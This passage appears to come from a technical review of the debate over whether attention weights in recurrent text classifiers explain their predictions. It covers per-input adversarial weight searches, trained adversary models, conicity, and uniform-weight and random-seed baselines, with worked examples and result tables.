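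Even if no single ignored word has a logit that reproduces the original prediction, a weighted average of two may. For example, a mixed review with a prediction of 0.5 has a logit of 0. Attention weights of 0.6 and 0.4 on two ignored words with logits of 2 and −3 also give a logit of 0, although either word alone would give a confident prediction.

Jain and Wallace searched for several distributions at once and rewarded them for differing from one another. Each distribution at the maximum still uses at most two words, because their whole objective is convex. Their optimiser can stop near the wrong corner, but for a two-class model a program can find the largest JSD without an optimiser by checking each word alone and each pair of words at the lower and upper limits of the logit. A review of 179 tokens has at most 32,041 such candidates.

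### Two texts with the same heat map

The per-token logits determine how far the weights can move. Consider two texts of four tokens with identical attention weights:

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight, both texts | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| Per-token logit, text A | −4.0 | −4.2 | −5.0 | −4.6 |
| Per-token logit, text B | 0 | 0 | −6 | 0 |

Both heat maps highlight token 3, and both predictions are close to zero. The search may change the prediction by up to $\varepsilon = 0.01$.

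In text A, the logit is −4.89 and the probability is 0.0075. The probability may rise by 0.01 to 0.0175, so the logit may rise to −4.03. The logit has no lower limit, because a probability of 0.0075 can't fall by 0.01. Moving all the weight to token 4 gives a logit of −4.6, a probability of 0.0100 and a JSD of 0.593. Moving it all to token 2 instead gives a probability of 0.0148 and the same JSD, so the choice between them is arbitrary. Dividing the weight evenly between the two would lower the JSD to 0.526. No set of weights can give a JSD above 0.593 for this text, so the limit on the output doesn't reduce the highest JSD the search can reach.

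In text B, the logit is −5.1 and the probability is 0.0061. The logit may rise to −4.115. Only token 3 contributes to it, so token 3 must keep a weight of at least $4.115 / 6 = 0.686$. The furthest allowed distribution gives the remaining 0.314 to one other token, and its JSD from the original weights is 0.092. Text B has the same original weights as text A and as many free dimensions, but the search can't move far from those weights.

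Randomly shuffling the attention weights also affects the two texts differently. In text A, every possible shuffle leaves the probability within 0.009 of the original. In text B, three quarters of shuffles move the large weight away from token 3, and the probability jumps to 0.43.

A reader can't tell from the heat map and the prediction whether a text is like A or B. The map is accurate for both in one respect, since token 3 supplies 87% of the logit in text A and all of it in text B. But moving the attention to other tokens would substantially change the prediction only in text B.

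### Per-token predictions in trained networks

In trained recurrent networks, individual tokens often lead to similar predictions. Tutek and Šnajder plotted the per-token probabilities for a sentence from the film-review dataset SST, and most words gave nearly the same probability on their own as the whole sentence did. *Extending the recurrent neural network model for improved compositional modelling* (Tutek, 2022), a thesis, describes this as a thought experiment in which one token receives all the attention. In the ordinary model, the classifier remained confident regardless of which token received it.

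Tutek and Šnajder also averaged the per-token prediction probabilities over whole datasets, using texts the model classified correctly. An average of 0.5 would mean that a typical hidden state favours neither class. They tested how well the trained models performed with shuffled attention weights, and repeated this test on four of the datasets with two- and three-layer LSTMs. The table gives their results for ordinary models with additive attention.

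| Dataset | Average per-token probability, one layer | F1 (%), one layer | Fall in F1 after shuffling, one layer | Two layers | Three layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 0.887 | 95.9 | 3.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.811 | 90.9 | 14.1 | 5.6 | 0.0 |
| SST | 0.712 | 84.2 | 5.0 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| IMDB | 0.625 | 88.3 | 13.4 | 3.8 | 1.4 |
| Anemia | 0.568 | 92.4 | 22.4 | not tested | not tested |

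On AG News, the hidden state at an average word is enough by itself for a fairly confident prediction, and shuffling the attention weights does little damage. For the anemia records, a typical state carries almost no information about the class, and shuffling does the most damage. The newsgroup posts are an exception, because their average probability is high but shuffling still causes a large fall in F1.

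The average matters more for shuffling than for the search. Over many random shuffles, each position receives the same average weight, $1/T$, so the average logit is the unweighted mean of the per-token logits. The search needs only one or two words that originally received little weight and have suitable logits. An average of 0.625 on IMDB is therefore compatible with a very high JSD for many reviews, because a 179-token review has many words to choose from.

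Length also helps explain why shuffling did more damage on the datasets with longer texts. As Tutek points out, uniform weights give each token in a text of $T$ tokens a weight of $1/T$. Unless a longer text has proportionally more words that indicate the class, those words make up a smaller part of the average.

Tutek and Šnajder treat per-token probabilities as a test of faithfulness and argue that they should be high only at words relevant to the decision. But they define relevance by human judgement, so the test also measures plausibility. A network may have stored its evidence at a comma, which a human reader would judge irrelevant. It is safer to treat the probabilities as a measure of where the output layer could find enough evidence for its prediction.

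### Why the hidden states agree

The model is trained only to label the whole text correctly, so the hidden state at "was" need not preserve information about the word "was". Tutek distinguishes two ways the link between a word and its hidden state can weaken. In lateral information leakage, information from neighbouring states overpowers information from the word itself. In vertical information blockage, the network's gates erase the word's information.

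Sun and Lu mainly analysed a model that applies attention directly to word embeddings. They assumed balanced data in which every word is positive, negative or neutral, and examined how training changes the polarity scores. With suitably scaled attention scores, positive words tend towards large positive polarity scores and negative words towards large negative ones, while the scores of neutral words hardly change. In such a model, moving all the attention to a neutral word such as "was" should give a prediction near 0.5. In Jain and Wallace's BiLSTM, by contrast, the adversarial weights highlighted "was" and the prediction stayed at 0.01. If nearly all the weight was on that word, its hidden state alone must have led to a strongly negative prediction.

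Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, measured how similar the hidden states within a text are. Their measure, conicity, is the average cosine between each hidden state and the mean of all the states:

$$\text{conicity} = \frac{1}{T} \sum_t \cos\big(h_t, \bar{h}\big), \qquad \bar{h} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t h_t$$

Mohankumar and colleagues measured the conicity of LSTM hidden states, which is the average cosine similarity between each state and the mean of all the states in the input. Conicity is 1 if all the states point in the same direction. For ordinary LSTM models it ranged from 0.43 to 0.77 across the datasets, with 0.68 on SST, 0.69 on IMDB and 0.61 on the diabetes records. For vectors with random directions, it would be 0.25, 0.08 and 0.02 on those three. Mohankumar and colleagues conclude that the states lie in a narrow cone.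 Any attention-weighted average of them lies in the same cone, so different weights give similar context vectors and similar predictions.

They also found that the attention weights favoured punctuation. In Yelp reviews, punctuation marks made up 11.0% of the tokens but received 28.6% of the attention. This would be strange if each hidden state mainly represented its own word, but less so if the state at a full stop summarises the text before it.

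High conicity makes similar predictions more likely but doesn't guarantee them. A cosine of 0.69 is an angle of about 46 degrees, which is narrow only compared with the angles between random vectors in hundreds of dimensions. The logit depends on the states only through their product with $\theta$, so two states at a small angle can still have quite different per-token logits if they differ along $\theta$. Conicity also ignores the lengths of the vectors, whereas per-token logits measure the relevant similarity directly. The newsgroup posts had a conicity of 0.77, yet Tutek and Šnajder's own model for the same task lost 14.1 points of F1 after shuffling.

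### Deeper and simpler recurrent networks

If mixing context makes the per-token logits alike, more mixing should make the predictions less sensitive to changed weights. A second LSTM layer reads the hidden states of the first, which already contain context, and mixes them again. In Tutek and Šnajder's experiments, each added layer reduced the damage from shuffling the weights on all four datasets. Replacing the weights with uniform ones showed the same pattern. On IMDB, it lowered F1 by 10.0 points with one layer, 3.1 with two and 1.2 with three. With the original weights, F1 hardly changed as layers were added on IMDB, SST and AG News, so the reduced sensitivity did not come from worse classification on those datasets.

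Tutek and Šnajder call these results preliminary because they reused the settings they had chosen for single-layer models. Uniform weights are another possible explanation, since shuffling them has no effect. In their early experiments with dot-product attention, the weights always became uniform until they changed how they initialised the query. Something similar in the three-layer newsgroup model would explain why its F1 fell by exactly 0.0 under both changes. F1 is also a coarse measure, because it changes only when the predicted class does. A drop in the predicted probability from 0.99 to 0.60 can leave F1 unchanged but would far exceed the search's limit of 0.01. Tutek later added the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the true label, which does register such changes.

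Tutek also compared LSTMs with GRUs, a simpler kind of gated network, and with plain recurrent networks, which have no gates. Changing the attention weights had little effect on the predictions of the ordinary LSTM and GRU models, but more on those of the plain networks. Tutek attributes this to the plain networks learning, and therefore overfitting, more slowly.

### Evidence at only a few positions

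Hospital records with the diabetes code resemble text B. Suppose a discharge summary has 1,858 tokens, the state at "diabetic" has a per-token logit of 6, and every other state has a logit of −3. The negative value is reasonable for a classifier whose training data contain nearly five summaries without the code for every one with it. If "diabetic" gets 70% of the attention, the logit is $0.7 \times 6 - 0.3 \times 3 = 3.3$ and the predicted probability of diabetes is 0.964.

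With a limit of 0.01, the probability can fall to 0.954, which is a logit of 3.04. The weight $w$ on "diabetic" must then satisfy $6w - 3(1 - w) \ge 3.04$, so it can't go below 0.67. The remaining weight can be split among the other words in any way, but the JSD still reaches only about 0.22. With uniform weights, "diabetic" would get 1/1,858, and the probability would drop to 0.05.

Results on the diabetes records fit this explanation. Every change Tutek and Šnajder made to the trained weights reduced F1 to 0, meaning the model no longer identified any positive cases correctly. A summary without evidence of diabetes has a negative logit at almost every position, like text A, which is consistent with the high JSD that Jain and Wallace found for negative predictions.

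The length of the records probably contributes to the difference. Recurrent networks tend to lose information over long distances, so the word "diabetic" may influence the states in its own paragraph but not those a thousand tokens away. In a 19-word SST sentence, a strong word can influence every state.

The search could still reach a high JSD on a positive summary if the summary mentioned diabetes twice and the original weights ignored one of the mentions. The weight could then move from one "diabetic" to the other without changing the prediction. Jain and Wallace usually found only a low JSD for positive cases. Unless their optimiser missed such alternatives, the original weights must usually have covered most of the positions with strong evidence.

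## Training a second model to produce different weights

The per-input search finds weights that would have given the same prediction, but it doesn't show that any network would compute them. Wiegreffe and Pinter considered this a central flaw. They instead trained an adversary, a complete second model that copies the base model's predictions while computing different attention weights.

### Weights that no model computes

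Training adjusts the base model's attention scoring function together with its encoder and output layer. Jain and Wallace's per-input search, which Wiegreffe and Pinter labelled "No model trained" in a talk about the work, discards this function. Wiegreffe and Pinter object that this removes the reason attention looked like an explanation, which was that the model had learned to attend to particular words.

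The search also starts over for each text. It can move the weight to "was" in one review and to a comma in the next, and the two choices don't have to follow a common rule. Over the 4,356 IMDB test reviews, it sets about 780,000 weights. A trained adversary has to compute all of them with one set of parameters learned from other reviews.

In another respect, the trained adversary has more freedom than the search. The search keeps the base model's hidden states, while the adversary has its own encoder and output layer, so it can learn to attend to different positions and to encode the evidence in the hidden states at those positions.

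### The loss and the training

Wiegreffe and Pinter first train a base model in the usual way and save its predictions and attention weights. They then train a second network with the same architecture, using this loss for each text $i$:

$$\mathcal{L}^{(i)} = \mathrm{TVD}\big(\hat y_a^{(i)}, \hat y_b^{(i)}\big) - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}\big[\alpha_a^{(i)} \,\|\, \alpha_b^{(i)}\big]$$

The subscript $a$ stands for the adversary and $b$ for the base model. Minimizing the loss brings the two models' predictions closer while making their attention weights more different. $\lambda$ sets how much a change in KL divergence counts relative to a change in TVD. With $\lambda = 0.001$, one extra unit of KL divergence offsets an extra 0.001 of TVD. Each value of $\lambda$ requires a new adversary. Wiegreffe and Pinter's released script takes $\lambda$ and the base model's saved weights and predictions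 as inputs. They trained for 80 passes through the data on SST and 40 on the other datasets.

The loss doesn't use the true labels. If the base model misclassifies a sarcastic review as positive, the adversary lowers its loss by making the same error.

### How large the KL term can become

The KL divergence in the loss splits into two sums:

$$\mathrm{KL}[\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b] = \sum_t \alpha_{a,t} \ln \alpha_{a,t} + \sum_t \alpha_{a,t} \ln \frac{1}{\alpha_{b,t}}$$

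The left-hand sum is never above zero, and it reaches zero only when the adversary puts all its weight on one position. The right-hand sum is a weighted average of the values $\ln(1/\alpha_{b,t})$, so it can't exceed the largest of them, which belongs to the position with the smallest base weight. Putting all the weight on that position maximises both sums at once:

$$\max_{\alpha_a} \mathrm{KL}[\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b] = \ln \frac{1}{\min_t \alpha_{b,t}}$$

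The KL term is therefore largest when the adversary attends only to the word that the base model attended to least. The maximum is 6.9 if that word had a base weight of 0.001, and 13.8 if it had a weight of one millionth. The maximum has no fixed upper limit across texts, but it is always at least $\ln T$, because the smallest of $T$ weights can't be more than $1/T$. This lower bound is 2.9 for an average SST sentence, 5.2 for an average IMDB review and 7.5 for an average diabetes record.

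TVD, by contrast, can't exceed 1. With $\lambda = 1$, moving all the weight to a word with a base weight of 0.001 would lower the loss by 6.9, while fully reversing the prediction would raise it by 1 at most, so training could reduce the loss without preserving the predictions. With $\lambda = 0.001$, the same move subtracts only 0.0069 from the loss, so the total falls only if the TVD rises by less than that. This is why most of the useful values of $\lambda$ lie between 0.0001 and 0.001.

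Wiegreffe and Pinter trained with KL divergence but reported the results in JSD, and the two can differ considerably. Suppose the adversary has put all its weight on a word with a base weight of 0.001, then moves it to a word with a base weight of one millionth. The KL divergence doubles, while the JSD rises only from 0.689 to 0.693. The loss therefore keeps pushing the weight towards words with ever lower base weights, long after the heat map has completely changed.

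### What different weights cost

The table shows selected results on the test sets. JSD and TVD are averages over all texts, and F1 measures how well the adversary predicts the true labels.

| Dataset | λ | F1 | TVD from base model | JSD from base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 0 | 0.906 | 0.011 | 0.043 |
| IMDB | 0.0008 | 0.906 | 0.014 | 0.405 |
| IMDB | 0.001 | 0.905 | 0.022 | 0.615 |
| IMDB | 0.01 | 0.885 | 0.039 | 0.691 |
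| Diabetes | 0 | 0.779 | 0.012 | 0.098 |
| Diabetes | 0.0002 | 0.775 | 0.015 | 0.409 |
| Diabetes | 0.001 | 0.690 | 0.051 | 0.646 |
| Diabetes | 0.01 | 0.643 | 0.069 | 0.693 |
| Anemia | 0 | 0.936 | 0.008 | 0.056 |
| Anemia | 0.0005 | 0.942 | 0.017 | 0.481 |
| Anemia | 0.002 | 0.895 | 0.068 | 0.666 |
| SST | 0 | 0.816 | 0.032 | 0.075 |
| SST | 0.0005 | 0.828 | 0.031 | 0.100 |
| SST | 0.000525 | 0.823 | 0.036 | 0.514 |
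| SST | 0.001 | 0.815 | 0.038 | 0.623 |
| SST | 1 | 0.819 | 0.039 | 0.624 |

With $\lambda = 0$, the adversary is trained only to copy the predictions, yet its outputs still differ from them by an average of 0.011 on IMDB and 0.032 on SST. This is ordinary imitation error on unseen texts. It is also present in the other rows, so only part of their TVD comes from making the attention weights different. On IMDB, raising $\lambda$ from 0 to 0.001 increases the JSD from 0.043 to 0.615 but adds only 0.011 to the TVD, with practically no change in F1.

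Changing the attention weights without changing the predictions is harder on the diabetes records. A JSD of 0.409 has almost no effect on the predictions, but at 0.646 the TVD is 0.051 and F1 has dropped from 0.779 to 0.690. Only 319 of the 1,614 test records have the diabetes code. If they accounted for all of the difference, their average TVD would be 0.26, so an acceptable overall average can hide large changes in the predictions for positive cases.

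Even so, the most extreme diabetes adversary performs surprisingly well. Its F1 is 0.643, although its JSD of 0.693 means that it attends to almost none of the positions the base model used. When Tutek and Šnajder changed the attention weights of a trained diabetes model without retraining it, F1 fell to 0. The adversary probably did better because its encoder learned to encode the evidence at new positions.

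On SST the weights can move almost freely. Raising $\lambda$ by 5%, from 0.0005 to 0.000525, increases the JSD from 0.100 to 0.514. Raising it a thousandfold, from 0.001 to 1, has no visible effect on the weights or the predictions. At $\lambda = 1$ the loss does little to discourage changes in the predictions, but the adversary still preserves them, so changing the weights and preserving the predictions hardly conflict in these short sentences. The JSD probably stops near 0.62 because a 19-word sentence has few words with a negligible base weight. Moving all the attention to a word that had a weight of 0.03 gives a JSD of 0.625.

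Small differences between rows mean little, because a higher $\lambda$ doesn't always give a higher JSD between neighbouring settings. On IMDB, for example, raising $\lambda$ from 0.0004 to 0.0005 lowered the JSD from 0.202 to 0.141.

### Convex and concave curves

Wiegreffe and Pinter plotted the adversaries for each dataset with JSD on the horizontal axis and TVD on the vertical axis. A convex curve stays low at first and gets steeper later, so the weights can change a lot before the predictions change much. This supports the claim that attention is not explanation. A concave curve rises steeply at the start, so even a modest change in the weights changes the predictions a lot. They read that shape as evidence for attention as explanation.

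Most of the curves are convex. On IMDB, TVD rises by 0.003 over the first 0.36 of additional JSD, by 0.008 over the next 0.21, and by 0.017 over the last 0.08. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that this supports the view that attention weights are easy to manipulate. The clearest exception is the curve for positive diabetes cases alone, which is nearly concave. Jain and Wallace's search, a quite different method, also had trouble with those cases.

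The results of the per-input search lie well below the curves, which means that for the same change in the weights, the search disturbs the predictions much less than a trained adversary does. Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore call the size of the effect in the original experiments "a considerable exaggeration". Wiegreffe and Pinter (2020) put it more mildly in *Explaining machine learning models for natural language*, a summary for general readers. They wrote that very different weights with the same prediction do exist but are not necessarily as common as others had claimed, and that how common they are depends on the task and dataset.

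Part of the gap arises because the search optimises the weights directly on each test text and rejects any result with a TVD above 0.01, while the trained adversary has to generalise to texts it has never seen. On IMDB, SST and the diabetes records, the adversary's average TVD exceeds 0.01 even when it isn't trained to make its attention differ from the original model's. The charge of exaggeration is fair for the diabetes records, where the TVD at high JSD is several times the imitation error, but weak for SST, where different weights add less than 0.01 to an imitation error of 0.032.

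The base model and both kinds of adversary gave a positive score above 0.998 to an IMDB review containing the phrase "brilliant and moving performances by tom and peter finch". The search put all the attention on a single arbitrary word, while the trained adversary gave several words weights above 0.1. The KL term also favours a single word, so the trained adversary's attention is probably more even because it is hard to find one scoring function that isolates a neglected word in every text.

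### Two doubts about the protocol

Tutek and Šnajder were initially enthusiastic about the trained adversary, but found it hard to draw conclusions from it. One reason, they argue, is that a model that has to repeat every error of the base model will tend to learn the same patterns in the data, and therefore similar attention weights. A model that only had to classify equally well could differ more. If they are right, the curves overstate how hard it is to find different weights. But dropping the requirement to repeat errors would change the question, because models that make different errors give different predictions, and different attention weights would then be no surprise.

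Their other doubt is that a high JSD doesn't show whether an explanation is bad or just a different good one. The per-input search has the same weakness. Telling the two apart requires annotations of which words could reasonably support the label, and most of these datasets have none. Tutek and Šnajder repeated the experiment for completeness, using JSD instead of KL divergence in the loss, but based few conclusions on it.

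### Where an adversary keeps its evidence

Amini and Kosseim (2022), in *How (Un)Faithful is Attention?*, reran the protocol with a different loss and nine random seeds per dataset. They argued that $\lambda$ is necessary only because KL divergence has no upper limit, and replaced it with JSD, which does have one. After scaling both terms to run from 0 to 1, they could drop $\lambda$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{\mathrm{TVD}}{0.5} - \frac{\mathrm{JSD}}{0.693}$$

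The maximum TVD is 0.5 here because they computed it from the model's single output number, without adding the probability of the other class. On this scale, a TVD of 0.02 means the predicted probability changed by 0.04. They reused Wiegreffe and Pinter's code for the measures, and the two sets of results for IMDB and SST are very close, so the TVDs in the earlier table are probably on the same halved scale.

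Their most useful addition compares a BiLSTM with an encoder that processes each word separately. They also made artificial sentiment datasets with texts of 50 to 100 tokens. In one, every text contains a single positive or negative word, and all the other tokens are "something". In another, every token is a sentiment word that agrees with the label.

| Dataset | Encoder | F1, base model | F1, adversary | TVD | JSD |
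|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, one sentiment word | BiLSTM | 0.974 | 0.947 | 0.015 | 0.693 |
| Artificial, one sentiment word | word by word | 0.975 | 0.221 | 0.231 | 0.393 |
| Artificial, all sentiment words | BiLSTM | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.680 |
| Artificial, all sentiment words | word by word | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.690 |
| IMDB | BiLSTM | 0.908 | 0.889 | 0.038 | 0.691 |
| IMDB | word by word | 0.882 | 0.158 | 0.190 | 0.689 |
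| SST | BiLSTM | 0.830 | 0.823 | 0.034 | 0.626 |
| SST | word by word | 0.816 | 0.605 | 0.173 | 0.656 |
| Anemia | BiLSTM | 0.935 | 0.901 | 0.058 | 0.693 |
| Anemia | word by word | 0.915 | 0.832 | 0.093 | 0.692 |
| Diabetes | BiLSTM | 0.733 | 0.729 | 0.018 | 0.693 |
| Diabetes | word by word | 0.665 | 0.134 | 0.147 | 0.691 |

The texts with one sentiment word are the clearest test, because only that word indicates the label and an adversary that attends elsewhere should fail. With the word-by-word encoder, it does fail. Its F1 was 0 in six of the nine runs and 0.662 in the other three, and 0.662 is roughly what a model gets by calling every text positive. With the BiLSTM, the adversary attends to entirely different positions from the base model and still has an F1 of 0.947. This is possible only because the recurrent encoder carries the sentiment from the informative word to a nearby "something",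 where the attention picks it up.

This result supports the view that context in the hidden states weakens the link between a weight and a word. It also shows that a trained adversary can succeed on texts where the evidence is in one place, if it can retrain the encoder. A high JSD from this test therefore doesn't imply that the evidence was spread across many of the base model's hidden states.

Amini and Kosseim combined the two measures into a faithfulness score, the scaled TVD divided by the scaled JSD, with a maximum of 1. On the real datasets, it ranges from 0.014 (AG News) to 0.116 (the anemia records) for BiLSTM models and from 0.186 to 0.444 for word-by-word models. These differences are large enough to make the ranking of the two encoders convincing, but the scores for individual BiLSTM models are less convincing because imitation error also raises the score. On SST, for example,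 the BiLSTM score of 0.076 comes from a TVD of 0.034, and Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversary had a TVD of 0.032 without any pressure to change its attention.

Without $\lambda$ there is also no curve. Training drives the JSD close to its maximum in nearly every case, as Amini and Kosseim acknowledge, so each dataset shows only how much the predictions change when the weights change completely. The score doesn't show whether a smaller change in the weights would have left the predictions unchanged.

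Amini and Kosseim's diabetes result conflicts with Wiegreffe and Pinter's. At a JSD of 0.693, their BiLSTM adversary had a TVD of 0.018 and lost almost no F1, while Wiegreffe and Pinter's had a TVD of about 0.07 and lost a good deal. Amini and Kosseim attribute the difference to their base model, which had an F1 of 0.733, compared with 0.775 for the original. The new loss may also have contributed, since JSD is close to its maximum when attention moves to any word with a low base weight, whereas KL divergence keeps increasing as attention moves to the word with the lowest. It is therefore less certain that the diabetes records resist a trained adversary than that they resist the per-input search.

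Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022), in *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, examined the adversary's own hidden states. They ranked the states in each text by attention weight and pooled the states of equal rank across texts. For each pool, they estimated the mutual information with the model's output, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. In normally trained BiLSTM models with additive attention, the rankings by attention weight and by mutual information agreed well, with an average correlation of 0.92 (1 is perfect agreement).

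They then trained adversaries with Wiegreffe and Pinter's loss on seven classification datasets and repeated the measurement. The correlation fell by only 0.02 to 0.09. The AG News result is the most informative because the adversary changed the attention weights by a JSD of 0.664 and the predictions by a TVD of just 0.009, and the correlation fell by 0.05. On the tweets about drug reactions, the JSD was only 0.194, so a stable correlation there is not very informative.

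In both models, the hidden states that get more attention tend to contain more information about the output, even though the two heat maps highlight different words. The measurement pools many texts, so it can't establish that any single heat map is reliable. It also covers only the hidden states and doesn't show which words their information came from.

### What a matching model proves

According to Jacovi and Goldberg, the trained adversary and the per-input search rest on different assumptions. The trained adversary relies on the model assumption, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. If so, a base model and an adversary that always agree must reason in the same way. Their different heat maps then can't both describe that reasoning, so one such pair is enough to show that attention weights are not a faithful method of explanation.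 The per-input search instead compares different explanations for nearly identical decisions by one model on one text.

Jacovi and Goldberg describe the model assumption as one that researchers use, without judging whether it is sound. It looks doubtful for these networks, because the BiLSTM results suggest that an adversary often reaches the same prediction by a different process, storing the evidence elsewhere. Two heat maps could then differ because the two models work differently, and each could be a fair account of its own model.

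A successful adversary shows that the architecture and the predictions together don't determine the heat map. Someone who sees "waste" highlighted therefore can't conclude that a network of this kind must rely on the state at "waste" to judge the review correctly. Whether the base model itself relied on that state is a separate question, which the per-input search tests more directly because it leaves the base model's hidden states unchanged.

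A real model computes the adversary's weights, unlike the search's, so anyone who drew a heat map of that model would see them. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019) found in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* that a model's own attention weights can mislead readers about what its predictions depend on.

### Small datasets and other tasks

An adversary needs enough training texts to learn to imitate the original model. Naim and Asher (2024), in *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, applied Wiegreffe and Pinter's algorithm to four datasets and compared the two models' predictions. The root-mean-square difference was 0.01 on AG News, 0.03 on IMDB, 0.08 on SST and 0.20 on the newsgroup posts. AG News has 60,000 training texts, while the newsgroup dataset has 1,426. With a BiLSTM, Amini and Kosseim's adversary also lost more F1 on the newsgroups than on any other real dataset,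 dropping from 0.935 to 0.865. A high TVD on a small dataset can thus come from poor imitation, so it shouldn't be taken as evidence that the attention weights are hard to replace.

Naim and Asher used the adversaries to argue for attention. They removed the part of each set of weights that has no effect on the context vector, and report that the remainder is nearly the same in both models wherever the adversary imitates the base model successfully. Their proof assumes that both sets of weights average the same hidden states into the same context vector. A trained adversary has its own hidden states and only has to match the final prediction, so the proof doesn't apply to it, and the similarity they measured needs another explanation.

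All of these results come from two-class tasks. Wen and colleagues also tried to train adversaries for the bAbI questions and for SNLI sentence inference, but could not get them to produce different weights. They give no figures for these attempts. Jain and Wallace's search had found different weights for many texts in both tasks, so the weights exist, and the difficulty is getting one model to compute them consistently. The answer may depend more on attention in these tasks, since a model that chooses among several outputs has fewer ways to reach the same prediction. The training may also have failed because a value of $\lambda$ that works for a two-class model may not suit one with dozens of possible answers.

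## Baselines for judging adversarial weights

A JSD of 0.6 between two sets of attention weights means little if the classifier would do as well without attention, or if two ordinary training runs would differ by as much. Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore ran three controls alongside the trained adversary. They replaced the learned attention weights with uniform ones, retrained the base model from different random seeds, and passed the base model's attention weights to a simpler classifier that reads one word at a time.

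### Uniform weights

The uniform-weights control tests whether a task needs attention. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained the same BiLSTM classifier with every attention weight fixed at $1/T$, so the context vector is the average of the hidden states. If the task needs attention, this model's F1 should be well below the base model's.

| Dataset | F1, learned weights | F1, uniform weights | Difference |
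|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.069 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.039 |
| IMDB | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.023 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.009 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.942 | 0.934 | 0.008 |
| AG News | 0.964 | 0.960 | 0.004 |

Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that AG News and the newsgroup posts can't be used to settle the dispute, because "attention is not explanation if you don't need it", and dropped both from their other experiments. They kept SST as a borderline case. The differences between datasets are small, since the newsgroup test set has only 334 posts and a drop of 0.008 there amounts to about three extra mistakes. SST was also an outlier in the adversarial experiment. The uniform model combined different weights with similar predictions better than the trained adversaries did, even though it hadn't been trained to copy the base model.

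If a news classifier works equally well with uniform attention weights, finding other weights that preserve its predictions proves little. That is a reason to drop the dataset from tests of adversarial weights, but it also leaves little reason to present the original weights, or heat maps of them, as an explanation.

One weakness of the control is that retraining lets the encoder adapt to uniform weights. Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019) measured this effect in *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* by also imposing uniform weights on a network trained with ordinary attention. On IMDB, accuracy fell by 0.8 points when the weights were uniform throughout training and testing, but by 6.3 points when they were uniform only at test time. So a network can learn to classify reviews without attention, but one trained with attention, which is the kind a heat map describes, does depend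 on its weights to some extent. On AG News the two drops were 0.1 and 0.7 points, so the weights matter little there in either case.

*How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?* (2022) applied a similar control to pretrained transformers, replacing their attention matrices with constant ones. It froze the network and trained only a classifier on top, on the grounds that fine-tuning would change all the network's parameters and arguably answer a different question.

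### One text or two

Most of the tasks in this dispute involve a single text. Vashishth and colleagues compared them with tasks that pair two texts, such as sentence inference and question answering, and with translation. The table gives their results for additive attention. Scores are percent accuracy, except for Multi30k, an English-German translation dataset, which is scored in BLEU.

| Dataset | Input | Score, learned weights | Change, uniform in training and testing | Change, uniform in testing only | Change, shuffled in testing |
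|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | one text | 83.4 | −1.0 | −0.8 | −1.7 |
| IMDB | one text | 90.7 | −0.8 | −6.3 | −5.1 |
| AG News | one text | 96.4 | −0.1 | −0.7 | −0.9 |
| SNLI | two texts | 75.7 | −41.8 | −42.9 | −41.0 |
| MultiNLI | two texts | 61.1 | −26.6 | −28.7 | −27.6 |
| CNN | two texts | 63.4 | −30.8 | −55.9 | −54.8 |
| bAbI, one fact | two texts | 96.1 | −44.4 | −63.4 | −67.8 |
| Multi30k | translation | 31.3 | −10.4 | −29.4 | −29.7 |

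In single-text tasks, the attention score for a hidden state depends only on that state and on learned parameters that are the same for every text. Vashishth and colleagues argue that attention then works as a gate, letting through more or less of each state according to its content. In two-text tasks, the score also depends on the other text. They conclude that attention weights reflect the reasoning behind a prediction in two-text tasks but not in single-text tasks.

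The network's design accounts for much of the contrast. In the sentence-inference model, the classifier receives only a weighted average of the first sentence's hidden states, so the second sentence affects the result only by changing the weights. With uniform weights, the classifier has to predict whether one sentence follows from another from only one of them. Its accuracy on SNLI drops to 33.9%, which is chance for three classes. Any network built this way would fail under uniform weights, whether or not its heat maps were good explanations. A fairer test would give the classifier another way to use the second sentence.

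A model can need attention without needing one particular set of weights. Jain and Wallace found very different weights that gave nearly the same output for many SNLI and bAbI texts, even though randomly shuffling the weights ruins accuracy on both tasks. Most other weights change the answer, but an adversarial search succeeds if it finds one set that doesn't.

The claim about single texts is too broad as well. A gate that blocks every state except the one at "diabetic" determines the prediction, so weights can act as a gate and still matter. The hospital records in the Diabetes dataset are single texts, and uniform weights lower F1 more there than on any other dataset Wiegreffe and Pinter tested. Vashishth and colleagues' single-text datasets contained only reviews and news, where evidence tends to be plentiful. The number of positions that hold evidence may matter as much as the number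 of texts.

They also asked people whether the three brightest words in each of 200 heat maps per task were relevant to the prediction. Half of the maps had shuffled weights. On IMDB, the judges found the brightest words relevant in 84% of the original maps and 12% of the shuffled ones, but shuffling reduced the model's accuracy only from 91% to 84%. The original IMDB maps were therefore mostly plausible, although the predictions seldom depended on them. On bAbI, shuffling reduced accuracy from 98% to 24%.

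*Is Attention Explanation?*, a survey of the debate by Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, counts this study among the arguments that attention can be an explanation for some language tasks. The division by task does not hold for transformers. When Vashishth and colleagues shuffled the attention weights in BERT, a pretrained transformer, performance also fell substantially on tasks with a single input text.

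### Different random seeds

A random seed determines the random choices in training, such as the network's starting parameters. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight models that differed only in their seeds and compared their attention weights with those of the base model. The differences provide a baseline for judging adversarial weights. If retraining with a new seed already changes the weights a lot, an equally large change produced by an adversary is not unusual.

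The weights stayed close to the base model's on SST but varied widely on the diabetes records without the code. The high JSDs that Jain and Wallace found for these records are therefore less impressive than they look. Almost any position in such a record can support the answer "no", so training probably does little to favor one position over another.

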